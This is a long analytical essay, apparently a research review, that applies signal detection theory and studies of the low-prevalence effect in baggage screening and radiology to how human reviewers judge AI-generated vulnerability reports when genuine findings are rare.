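A reviewer with a d' of 2 who is trying to be right as often as possible should miss 16% of genuine findings when the base rate is 50%, and 68% when it is 5%. Such a rise in misses therefore doesn't show that the reviewer has become careless or prejudiced against AI-written reports. The reviewer may have reasoned correctly about the wrong objective. For this reason, Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, insist that researchers should only speak of "optimality *for* X", where X is a specific outcome such as accuracy or reward.

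A higher miss rate alone is therefore not evidence of bias. A reviewer with the same d' whose misses rose only to 50% would be too lenient if they were aiming for accuracy. Landy describes such under-adjustment as typical in laboratory experiments, where people move their criterion in the right direction but less than would be optimal in theory. To show that a reviewer is biased, we would need to know their d', the base rate, how serious each type of error is relative to the other, and what the project had asked them to do.

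Grading reviewers on accuracy in effect rewards them for missing most of the rare findings, and telling them to be more careful won't change that. In their test of how people check AI drafts, Peh and colleagues separately score whether candidates catch the planted errors and whether they leave correct statements alone, since scoring only the errors caught would favour people who were suspicious of everything. A project could likewise score reviewers in the vulnerability queue on genuine findings accepted as well as false claims rejected. Telling reviewers that misses are very serious may not be enough, because Lynn and colleagues note that people in experiments do not easily adjust their criterion to the payoffs.

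### What the calculation assumes

The formula needs a value for p, and reviewers seldom have a reliable one. At curl, p fell and recovered within a year. A reviewer with a d' of 2 who settled on the best criterion for 5%, and did not notice a recovery to 15%, would miss about 102 of the 150 genuine findings in the next 1,000 reports, compared with about 67 under the best criterion for 15%. Even reviewers who have an accurate figure may give it too little weight. *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning* describes a large body of research in which people underused base rates given to them in writing.

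The formula also assumes that the two curves are equally wide, which is doubtful for vulnerability reports. When the widths differ, the curves cross twice, and Landy points out that a single line is then no longer the best rule. If, for example, the false curve is one and a half times as wide as the genuine one, and their peaks are two of the genuine curve's standard deviations apart, the likelihood ratio peaks at about 7.4 and then falls. An extremely polished report is then weaker evidence that the finding is genuine than a fairly polished one. At any base rate below about 12%, no report, however convincing, would be more likely genuine than false, and the most accurate policy would be to reject everything.

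Finally, d' might not stay the same when the base rate changes. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) say that visual search research consistently finds that rarity mainly shifts the criterion. One exception is *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, which reports a significant difference in d' between low and high prevalence, although the difference in the criterion was far larger.

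Evidence from medicine also gives reason to doubt that a reviewer's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed as the base rate falls. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rarer. Something similar could easily happen with AI claims, because whatever lowers the base rate can also change how hard the claims are to judge. If the base rate falls because people are submitting many obviously false claims, the average false claim becomes easier to reject and specificity rises. If it falls because the easy bugs have already been reported, the remaining genuine findings are likely to be subtle, and sensitivity drops.

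### When false claims become more convincing

AI systems can also make false claims look more like genuine ones, which lowers d'. In the formula for the best criterion, the term for rarity is divided by d', so the criterion becomes more extreme as d' shrinks. With weaker evidence, the reviewer has to rely more on the base rate. This table gives the share of genuine findings that a reviewer would miss when maximising accuracy.

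| Base rate | d' = 3 | d' = 2 | d' = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 16% | 31% |
| 15% | 18% | 45% | 89% |
| 5% | 30% | 68% | 99% |
| 1% | 51% | 90% | nearly 100% |

A recovery in the base rate might therefore help less than it seems to. At curl, the recovery came with false reports that were harder to dismiss. Nobody has measured d' for the curl team, but if d' had fallen from 2 to 1 while the base rate rose from 5% to 15%, a reviewer who aimed for accuracy would have missed 89% of genuine findings, up from 68%.

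*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment suggesting that physicians may struggle to detect malfunctions in a diagnostic AI system. Requiring them to make an independent assessment did not improve their oversight. The paper proposes that AI systems provide better cues, such as indicators of uncertainty. These findings may not apply to software maintainers, who can often run the code and see what happens.

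That option is valuable because better evidence raises d', which changing the criterion cannot do. At a base rate of 5%, raising d' from 2 to 3 cuts the share of genuine findings that an accuracy-maximising reviewer misses from 68% to 30%, while the false acceptance rate stays at about 0.7%. JFrog's tests of the SQLite advisories produced such evidence. How long a reviewer should spend on these checks depends on the budget.

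## Do baggage screeners and radiologists miss more when targets are rare?

In theory, a reviewer who aims only for accuracy should miss a much larger share of genuine findings when they are rare. People who search images do miss more targets when targets are rare, but the increase is usually smaller than theory predicts for such a reviewer. Most of the evidence comes from simulated baggage screening and radiology. None of these experiments had people judge AI-generated claims, so applying the results to the vulnerability queue is an inference.

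### Tools and weapons

The modern research began with a 2005 paper by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Volunteers searched for a tool in cluttered displays somewhat like X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They almost never reported a tool that wasn't there.

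Psychologists already knew that people overlook rare signals in vigilance tasks, where a lapse of attention can make them miss a brief event. Screening is different, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, because the image stays in view until the searcher decides to move on. The volunteers in 2005 could look for as long as they wanted and still missed a larger share of the tools when tools were rare.

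Two years later, Wolfe and colleagues repeated the experiment with X-ray images of bags, which were harder to search. Volunteers missed about 20% of the weapons when half of the bags contained one, and more than 40% when 2% did. False alarms were now common enough to measure, and they fell as weapons became rarer, which suggests that people were demanding more evidence before they reported a weapon.

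Professional screeners show the effect too. In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues published a study of 125 newly trained US Transportation Security Administration officers, who searched simulated bags as part of their final evaluation. Half the bags contained a threat in one block of trials, and at most 5% did in each of the other four. The officers found a larger share of the threats when threats were common. However, that was also the only block in which they learned after each bag whether they had been right, so the study can't fully separate the effect of rarity from the effect of feedback.

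Miss rates reported from real checkpoints are much higher. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a figure of up to 95% for baggage screeners. We can't tell how much of that is due to rarity, because the figure comes without a measure of how often the same screeners would miss the same items if threats were common.

### Hasty key presses

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many of these misses happened because people pressed the wrong key. Someone who has answered "no tool" dozens of times in a row, every few seconds, may notice a tool just as they press "no tool" again. To test this, they asked 20 young adults to look for tools in displays of 3 to 18 objects. Each person saw 1,400 displays, in blocks where 50%, 10% or 2% contained a tool. Ten of them could press a key during the next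 display to reverse the answer they had just given. The table shows the share of tools that people missed.

| | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction key | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Correction key, before corrections | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Correction key, after corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |

At the lowest prevalence, people with the key caught well over half of their misses. People without it slowed down slightly after missing a tool, though nobody had told them they had missed it, so they had probably noticed some of their misses.

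Fleck and Mitroff's results don't justify their firm conclusion that prevalence does not affect error rates when people can correct their answers. Even with corrections, misses rose from 4% to 10% when targets were rare, and a test on only ten people could easily fail to detect a real rise of that size.

If haste were the only cause, slowing people down should also reduce misses. Wolfe and colleagues tested this in their baggage research by giving volunteers "speeding tickets" for fast answers, but misses stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff replied that monitoring their own speed may have distracted the volunteers, or that the volunteers may have simply waited before searching.

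Rich and colleagues (2008) helped explain the disagreement by comparing an easy search, in which the target stands out at once, with a difficult one, in which people have to inspect items more closely. Forcing people to wait before answering removed the prevalence effect in the easy search but not in the difficult one. Misses in the easy search seemed to be slips in responding, whereas in the difficult search people seemed to stop looking too soon. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) gave people a key to correct their answers in a simulated baggage search, and they still missed more targets when targets were rare.

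Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (2013), in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning*, removed the "no target" key. Their 36 students clicked on a weapon if they saw one and otherwise let the image disappear after four seconds. Over 400 training bags, students who saw weapons in half of the bags found 75% of them, and students who saw weapons in a fifth of the bags found 57%. Practice might explain that gap, since the first group had seen 200 weapons and the second only 80. Hasty "no" responses can't, because students had no key for them. Both groups then searched a final 100 bags, a fifth of which contained weapons, and the first group found 78% of the weapons and the second 72%. The first group's hit rate therefore didn't fall when weapons became rarer, at least within 100 bags.

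Eye tracking gives another reason to doubt that slips explain all the misses. As targets become rarer, searchers look directly at fewer of the objects in each image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. A correction key is little help when the searcher never looked at the target.

When targets are rare, accidental key presses probably explain much of the increase in misses in fast, easy searches, but less of it in slow, difficult ones. A maintainer who spends an hour on a vulnerability report is unlikely to reject it by pressing the wrong key. Experiments in which people answer every few seconds may therefore overstate how much rarity would increase misses in slower reviews.

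### Rare kinds of target

Even when targets are common overall, some kinds of target may hardly ever appear. Mitroff and Biggs (2013), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, studied this with data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players inspect simulated X-rays of carry-on bags. The data came from more than 20 million searches between December 2012 and March 2013, according to Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013). Players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, from oversized bottles to dynamite. Thirty of these each appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags, and players found them 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of bags.

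Half of the bags contained an illegal item, so players had no reason to expect an empty bag. They missed the rarest items for reasons specific to those items. Detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by roughly the same number of percentage points. This relationship accounted for about 92% of the variation in detection between items.

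Players may have become less ready to report the rarest items, or they may never have learned what those items looked like. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Players of a phone game also have less reason to study the rare items than professional screeners do.

The same problem could arise in medicine. About 0.5% of screening mammograms show a cancer, but architectural distortion, one of the signs of cancer, appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases. Mitroff explains in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, that a disease can be present in 1% of cases while its individual signs are far rarer. Something similar might happen with vulnerability reports, although nobody has tested it. A reviewer could be good at recognising common memory errors and still reject a genuine report of an unusual flaw, even in a queue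 with a high overall base rate.

### Cancers hidden in ordinary work

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested expert radiologists during their normal work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms with invented names and records to the workflow of a hospital's breast-screening service. Fifty were from women with cancer and 50 from women who had remained free of it for at least two years. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported recognising it as a test. The extra cases raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%.

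Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. This time, half of the cases they saw had cancer.

| | Clinic, about 1% prevalence | Laboratory, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. Most of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic were visible. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

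The 30% miss rate in the clinic is imprecise because it comes from a single reading of each of the 50 cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 44%. The cases were also an unusual selection, and included some mammograms on which an earlier radiologist had overlooked a cancer that was visible in hindsight. Wolfe cautioned in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that the 30% did not measure the hospital's overall performance. Other research puts the miss rate in breast screening at 20% to 30%, and Wolfe suggested that rarity might cause about half of those misses.

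That estimate depends on rarity having caused the difference, but the clinic differed from the laboratory in other ways too. The radiologists in the clinic believed they were deciding about real patients and had the rest of their caseload to get through, whereas in the laboratory they knew they were in a study.

Ideally the researchers would have changed only the prevalence, but that was impractical. If they had raised it even to 10% in the clinic, the radiologists would have noticed immediately. If they had lowered it to 1% in the laboratory, each radiologist would have had to read about 5,000 cases to see the 50 cancers, which would have taken around 150 hours at the pace of the laboratory session.

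Evans and colleagues argue that the change of setting is unlikely to explain their result. Radiologists should be more motivated when they think a patient's health is at stake, so if anything they should have missed fewer cancers in the clinic. This is a good response to the concern that they tried harder in the laboratory, but it doesn't address the different consequences of a false alarm. A false alarm in the clinic means calling back a healthy woman for more tests, while in the laboratory it has no consequences. Radiologists might flag more cases in the laboratory for that reason alone, even if they thought cancer was equally rare in both places.

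The paper suggests a future study that would insert the same cases at two stages of real clinical work, initial screening and the follow-up of suspicious results, where cancer is much more common. Both groups of radiologists would then believe they were treating patients, although follow-up also differs from screening in other ways.

### An unchanged ROC curve

The figures from Evans and colleagues imply a d' of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. The radiologists appear to have become worse at telling cancers from healthy cases when cancer was rare, as well as more reluctant to flag them. But the sample is too small to establish that d' fell, and earlier research by Gur and colleagues (2003) gives a reason to doubt it.

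The researchers had readers interpret chest X-rays at several levels of prevalence in a laboratory. The planned range was about 33% down to about 2%, according to the project's entry on Grantome, a database of research grants. They found no significant effect of prevalence on the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

To draw this curve, researchers ask readers to rate how confident they are that each image is abnormal. They then calculate the hit rate and false alarm rate the reader would have had by flagging only the images with the highest rating, then those with the two highest ratings, and so on. Each pair of rates is a point on the curve. The area under the curve is the probability that the reader gives a randomly chosen abnormal image a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

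The area doesn't depend on the cut-off the reader uses, because the curve covers every cut-off. *Receiver operator characteristic analysis primer* presents this as the measure's advantage over sensitivity, specificity and accuracy. But it also allows a reader to miss many more targets without changing the area. If the two bell curves are equally wide, a d' of 2 corresponds to an area of 0.92, whether the reader misses 16% of targets or 68%.

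The result is therefore evidence that rarity does not reduce discriminability, but it doesn't show that misses stay the same. Gur and colleagues reanalysed their data in 2008 and found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a shift in the criterion.

Other researchers have avoided the problem of comparing a clinic with a laboratory by keeping the images and setting the same and changing only what radiologists expect. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues showed 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest X-rays twice. Fifteen of the images were abnormal, but the researchers told different groups to expect 9, 15 or 22 abnormal images. The area under the curve did not differ significantly, according to a trade-press summary of the study, Health Imaging's *Radiology*.

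Expectations did affect how long radiologists looked. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* analyses viewing times from this experiment and a similar one. Radiologists spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image when they expected few abnormalities, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected many.

*Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making* (Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues, 2016) used the same approach with 13 trainee radiologists and ten short videos of the inside of the colon, five of which showed a polyp. The trainees identified 71% of the polyps when they expected a prevalence of 20%, 86% when they expected 50%, and 75% when they expected 80%. The difference between 20% and 50% was statistically significant, but it probably came mainly from two of the five polyps, and the drop at 80% makes it hard to interpret.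 Fanshawe and colleagues concluded that expectations had no large effect.

Studies in which readers are told that 20% or 30% of cases are abnormal are poorly suited to testing whether readers miss more when targets are rare. Those readers still expect to find something every few minutes, while a radiologist who screens for breast cancer might read several hundred mammograms between cancers.

### Experts who missed fewer of the rare cancers

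Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, found no rise in radiologists' misses when targets were rare. Ten radiologists and ten novices each looked at 2,000 lung images, half of which contained a lesion that the researchers had inserted. Bullae, which are air pockets and usually harmless when single, appeared in 40% of the images. Ground-glass nodules, which can be early cancers, appeared in 8%, and cancers appeared in 2%.

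| | Bullae missed | Nodules missed | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 6.7% | 8.7% | 11.5% |
| Radiologists | 4.3% | 1.7% | 1.5% |

The novices' misses rose as the lesions became rarer, but the differences were not statistically significant. The radiologists, by contrast, missed the common, harmless lesions significantly more often than either of the serious ones. Radiologists often leave a single bulla out of their reports even when they see it, so they may have had less practice looking for it. They also know that a missed cancer can be fatal, which is a reason to require less evidence for cancer than for a bulla.

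The task was much easier than reading a mammogram. Each image appeared for at most a second, but the lesions were larger than the surrounding blood vessels and differed in shade, so even a novice could recognise them. The radiologists' d' was above 4.4 in every session. With so little overlap between targets and non-targets, a stricter criterion would have produced few extra misses.

We can also learn little about very rare targets from the experiment. In Airport Scanner, players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, so a prevalence of 2% for one kind of target among several may not be low enough to make people miss more. Nakashima's results are better evidence that experts can keep finding a rare but serious kind of target when it is easy to recognise and they often see other targets. A reviewer who often accepts minor vulnerabilities might likewise stay alert to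 the occasional severe one if it is easy to recognise.

### A list that is half cancers

Researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden studied the reverse case, in which a rare disease becomes common on the reading list. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme, half from women diagnosed with breast cancer within two years and half from women who were not. Three radiologists read the mammograms without being told this proportion. As in normal Swedish practice, two of them read each case, and they discussed any that either had flagged. After a six-week break, they read the cases again with a commercial AI system. The researchers compared both sets of decisions with those other radiologists had made at the original screening.

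| | Original screening | Study, without AI | Study, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 39% | 19% | 25% |
| Healthy women recalled | 2% | 33% | 14% |

The study radiologists missed half as many cancers as the original readers, but they would have recalled 124 of the 379 healthy women, whereas the original readers recalled six. The authors think the radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common on the list and unconsciously became more willing to flag cases. In ordinary screening, where only three or four women in a thousand have cancer, that false alarm rate of 33% would mean recalling about 330 healthy women for every thousand screened.

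A change of criterion can't account for all of this. The original readers had a d' of about 2.4. If they had become lenient enough to miss only 19% of the cancers, they would have recalled about 6% of the healthy women, not 33%. The study radiologists' d' was only about 1.3. Unlike the original readers, they couldn't see earlier mammograms, biopsy history or reported symptoms, which probably made it harder to tell women with cancer from healthy women. As in the American study, they also knew that their decisions wouldn't affect any patient.

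The comparison also favours the original readers. A recall often leads to a diagnosis, so the cancers they found were likely to count as cancers in the study. If they overlooked a slow-growing cancer and nobody diagnosed it within two years, the study counted the woman as healthy. A study radiologist who spotted the cancer would have been marked wrong.

AI support moved the radiologists partway back towards normal screening behaviour. The system flagged a case when its score passed a threshold that earlier researchers had set to match an average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening. When the radiologists saw its output, they dropped a suspicion 168 times and added one only six times. About a third of the dropped suspicions were cancers. Overall, they missed 39 cancers they had caught without AI and caught 16 they had missed. Their d' rose to about 1.75, so the AI helped them distinguish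 cancers from other cases as well as making them more reluctant to suspect cancer. The result suggests that a tool calibrated for a queue where targets are rare can lead people to miss more of them in a queue where they are common.

### How large is the effect in experts?

Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a target prevalence of about 50% with one between 1% and 30%. On average, people's criterion shifted towards "no target" by 1.8 standard deviations at low prevalence, which is a very large effect for psychology. They found no reliable change in d'. The shift tended to be larger when the difference in prevalence was larger.

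The true average is probably smaller than 1.8. Small studies tended to report larger shifts than big ones, which may mean that small studies with unimpressive results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. Studies that told people after every answer whether they were right also found larger shifts, and people at work seldom get such prompt feedback.

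Expertise made no significant difference in this analysis, but experts and novices may still respond differently. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, compared medical professionals with novices as they classified images of white blood cells, including blast cells, which can indicate leukaemia. When participants received feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report blast cells as their prevalence fell from half of the images to a fifth, but the effect was smaller among the professionals. Without feedback, there was little or no effect in either group. Experts may still be affected in ordinary work, because the participants hadn't been told the prevalence, whereas a radiologist in a screening clinic already knows that cancer is rare.

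The effect seems fairly general across expert work. Evans and colleagues cite evidence of it in cervical cancer screening, and Fanshawe and colleagues list studies of mammograms, ankle X-rays and images of the lung arteries in which readers missed more or became less confident at low prevalence. The evidence for chest X-rays is weaker. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) gives the further example of drivers, who are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare. But few experiments have used a prevalence below 1%, the range in which breast and baggage screening take place.

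The best available estimate is that experts reading difficult images miss targets roughly twice as often when targets are very rare as when they are common. The miss rate rose from 12% to 30% in the American mammography study, and it was 19% on the Swedish list and 39% in the original screening. Both comparisons have confounds that could have exaggerated the difference, so rarity alone may well have a smaller effect.

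Even a doubling of the miss rate is modest compared with the change that an optimal criterion would produce. At 1% prevalence, a reader with the same d' as the American radiologists in the clinic would have missed almost every cancer if they had aimed only for accuracy. The radiologists missed 30%, which implies that they treated a miss as about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. If they had kept that weighting in the laboratory, where half of the cases had cancer, they would have flagged about 94% of the healthy cases instead of the 27% they did flag.

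## Why do reviewers change, and when does rarity make them accept more?

When targets become rare, people tend to want more evidence before they call something a target, and they stop searching sooner. Both changes cause misses. But in other experiments, as examples of a category became rare, people widened the category and accepted cases they had previously rejected. Which happens seems to depend largely on whether people find out if their answers were right.

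### Two thresholds

The leading explanation of the prevalence effect comes from a 2010 paper by Wolfe and Van Wert. In this account, a screener searching an X-ray of a bag compares one object at a time with a criterion for a weapon. They answer "weapon" as soon as an object passes, or "no weapon" if they reach their quitting threshold first. When weapons are rare, the criterion rises, so a partly hidden gun may not pass even if the screener looks straight at it. The quitting threshold also falls, so the screener may stop before getting to the gun.

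An experiment by Wolfe and Van Wert counts against the simpler explanation that people rush whichever answer they give most often. When 98% of the bags in a simulated baggage search contained a target, people took much longer over the rare "no" answers but gave "yes" answers no faster than before. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), reports that the criterion moved in the opposite direction from its shift when targets are rare, and that false alarms rose. A lower criterion accounts for the extra false alarms, and a higher quitting threshold for the long searches.

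In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell gradually over 1,000 trials. People's criterion and the time they took to answer "no" followed prevalence with a lag, but their d' and the time they took to answer "yes" did not change with it.

If the same thing happens in the vulnerability queue, a reviewer who sees few genuine reports will want a more convincing crash log before accepting one and will spend less time trying to reproduce the crash. Persuading the reviewer to accept weaker evidence would help only with the first problem, because a reviewer who gives up early may never see the crash.

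Early quitting can't directly explain every case. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied people who continuously monitored a changing display. The participants had no separate images to give up on, so the researchers attribute the effect to how much evidence people need before they respond to an item. Someone watching a live record of an AI agent's actions is in a similar position.

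### Perception and expectation

People can also look at a rare target without recognising it. In *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015), Hout and colleagues tracked people's eyes during ordinary searches and found that they sometimes looked directly at a rare target and failed to report it. People also missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, even in rapid sequences of pictures that they could not end early. A record showing that a reviewer opened every file in a vulnerability report would therefore be weak evidence that they had considered the flaw properly.

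Sometimes people answer from expectation alone. In one experiment, people could click on the target or, if they hadn't seen one, press a button to say it was there anyway. They used the button more when targets were common and the search was difficult. Ishibashi and Kita (2014) found that cues about how likely a target was could change both the miss rate and the criterion.

Trueblood and colleagues (2021) found that experts and novices became stricter by similar amounts when the target was rare. Both groups judged whether images of white blood cells showed blast cells. Participants were told the prevalence at the start of each block but got no feedback on individual answers.

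To find out why, the researchers used the diffusion decision model, which treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence that drifts until it reaches one of two boundaries, here "blast" or "not blast". Bias can move the starting point closer to one boundary, meaning the person favours an answer before seeing the image. It can also change the rate of drift, meaning the person reads the image itself as pointing more towards one answer. Lyu and colleagues summarise the results as showing that novices mainly shifted their starting point, while experts mainly changed how they evaluated the images.

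If this applies to people reviewing AI claims, the bias may be harder to correct in experts. In the model, an initial leaning towards one answer matters less when a decision requires more evidence, but a bias in how someone reads the evidence accumulates. An expert who expects a vulnerability report to be false might read each new detail sceptically, so giving them more time would not necessarily help. But the model describes quick judgments of single images, and it's unclear how well it fits an hour spent on a report.

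### When rarity widens a category

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments in which rarity had the opposite effect and made people accept more. In the first, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers lowered the share of blue dots from 50% to an eventual 6% for some of the students. By the last 200 dots, these students were calling dots blue that they had not called blue at the start. Judgments barely changed among the students for whom the share stayed at 50%.

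The effect was hard to prevent. People still showed it after being warned that blue dots would definitely become rarer, after being told to be consistent, and after also being paid for consistency. It made no difference whether blue dots became rarer suddenly or gradually. When blue dots became more common instead, people became less willing to call a dot blue.

Two of the experiments involved more complex judgments. In one, people judged whether 800 computer-generated faces were threatening, and threatening faces became rarer after the first 200. In the other, people acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 proposed scientific studies, and unethical proposals became rarer after the first 96. People began to see neutral faces as threatening more often and to reject more ethically ambiguous proposals. Rejecting a proposal means accepting that it is unethical, so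 in both experiments people had lowered their criterion for the rare category.

Levari and colleagues call this *prevalence-induced concept change*. It may happen because people judge things partly by how they rank among others they have seen recently. When most recent dots are purple, a bluish-purple one is among the bluest. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite later work by Levari that supports this idea. When he made a category rarer but also widened its range, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position, the effect shrank or disappeared.

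It is unclear how general the effect is. Albrecht and Spektor note that it appeared when people judged women's body sizes but not men's. They also point out that a system that learns to minimise its errors should do the opposite and favour the category that has become common. They trained a small neural network on examples that were evenly split at first and then 90% from one category. On a similarly lopsided test, it correctly identified all the common items but only 61% of the rare ones. The network had learned from correctly labelled examples, whereas nobody told the people in Levari's experiments whether they were right.

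### Why feedback changes the direction

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested directly whether feedback explained the disagreement. They analysed the answers of 51 people who judged coloured dots online, once with feedback after every answer and once without. Each time, 50% of the first 200 dots were blue, then 10% of the next 400. When blue dots became rare, people became less willing to call a dot blue if they got feedback, and more willing if they didn't. Their ability to tell the colours apart (d') changed little either way.

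The researchers propose that people try to behave consistently but monitor different things. Suppose someone with a d' of 2 judges 100 dots, half of them blue, with a criterion at the point where the two bell curves cross. They say "blue" 50 times and make about eight misses and eight false alarms. If only ten dots are blue and the criterion stays the same, they say "blue" about 23 times and make two misses and 14 false alarms.

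Someone without feedback notices only that they are saying "blue" much less often. They may suspect they have become too strict and start calling doubtful dots blue. With feedback, they can see that nearly all their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become stricter.

A second experiment with 48 people used shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded. The results were similar, except that people who had feedback first did not widen the category when the feedback stopped. They seem to have kept the strict criterion they had just learned.

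In a conference presentation, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) extended the idea to visual search. People looked for a T among Ls, with a T present in 80% of displays in some blocks and 20% in others. When Ts were rare, the 106 people who received feedback missed more of them and gave up sooner on displays without one. For the 98 people who received no feedback, rarity did not reliably change misses or search times, but it increased false alarms. Cox interprets this increase as the same widening of the category. However, a more lenient criterion should also have reduced misses, so the results match only half of the prediction.

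In more realistic tasks, removing feedback tends to eliminate the usual prevalence effect without clearly reversing it. This happened with the blood cells, for both novices and medical professionals. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe had a large online sample judge pictures of skin lesions. Without feedback, people were slightly more lenient when disease was rare, but the difference was not statistically significant. Studies in which people judge whether two photographs show the same face have found results ranging from a lenient shift to no shift.

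The reversal may be strongest when a category has no clear boundary. Lyu and colleagues suggest in the blood-cell paper that people can be fairly sure whether a letter is a T, but have no fixed standard for whether a colour is blue or a proposal is unethical. Reviewing AI claims involves both kinds of judgement. A reviewer can check whether a function exists in curl, but even Stenberg's team has changed its mind about whether a real bug counts as a vulnerability.

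People can also learn that targets are rare without feedback. Trueblood's participants became stricter because the researchers had told them the prevalence. A lenient shift therefore seems most likely when people have neither feedback nor a reliable idea of the base rate. This conclusion isn't certain, since Levari's participants widened their category even after hearing that blue dots would become rarer, although the warning didn't say by how much.

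The timing of feedback may matter too. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, feedback after every answer increased the shift towards "no target" by about one standard deviation. Summaries at the end of a block made no reliable difference, but that result rests on only six comparisons, all from one publication. We therefore know little about how annual figures like curl's would affect reviewers.

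### Experts and non-experts

Medical staff appear to have responded to rarity in opposite ways depending on their specialty in a Taiwanese study of hip X-rays. In *Hip fracture or not?*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2023) sent participants two sets of 50 images online, one with fractures in 80% of the images and the other with fractures in 20%. The experts were radiologists, orthopaedists and emergency physicians, who see hip fractures in their daily work. The non-experts were medical students and doctors from other specialties. Participants received no feedback while working through a set.

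| | Criterion (c), 80% prevalence | Criterion (c), 20% prevalence | Misses, 80% | Misses, 20% | False alarms, 80% | False alarms, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | −0.07 | +0.05 | 20% | 24% | 25% | 22% |
| Non-experts | 0.00 | −0.11 | 28% | 25% | 28% | 30% |

The experts became slightly stricter when fractures were rare, and the non-experts slightly more lenient. Neither group's d' changed much.

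This is weak evidence for a reversal. The difference between the two groups' shifts was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and neither shift was significant on its own. The two sets shared only 15 images, so the experts and non-experts may have differed in how they reacted to particular X-rays rather than to how common fractures were. Many people completed both sets, but the main analysis counted each of them as two different people.

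Zhang and colleagues suggest that experts have learned from years of practice to adjust to how common fractures are, while non-experts may assume that about half of the images show one. The non-experts may have worried more about the legal consequences of missing a fracture than of raising a false alarm. Experts may also provide their own feedback, because someone who recognises most fractures can tell from the images that few are present. Someone unsure of their answers may instead blame their own judgment when they keep answering "no fracture". But expertise doesn't always have this effect, since the medical professionals in the blood-cell study did not become stricter without feedback.

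The distinction could matter for AI claims because the people who check them are not always experts in the area. A maintainer who knows curl's code well might become stricter as false reports accumulate, while a volunteer new to the project might become more lenient.

### Two predictions for AI claims

None of these experiments involved AI claims, so any prediction about AI claims is an inference. If the feedback account is right, teams that learn the outcomes of their decisions should tend to become stricter when genuine findings become rare, while teams that neither learn the outcomes nor know the base rate should tend to accept weaker claims as genuine.

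Suppose the base rate falls from 15% to 5% and the reviewers have a d' of 2. Before the fall, they make equal numbers of misses and false acceptances, so they accept 15% of claims. A team with full feedback might raise its criterion until the two kinds of error were equal again. A team without feedback might lower its criterion until it accepted 15% of claims again. The table shows the results for 1,000 claims.

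| | Genuine findings accepted | Genuine findings missed | False claims accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of 15% | 100 | 50 | 50 | 67% |
| Base rate of 5%, same criterion | 33 | 17 | 56 | 37% |
| Base rate of 5%, errors balanced again | 26 | 24 | 24 | 52% |
| Base rate of 5%, still accepting 15% of claims | 39 | 11 | 111 | 26% |

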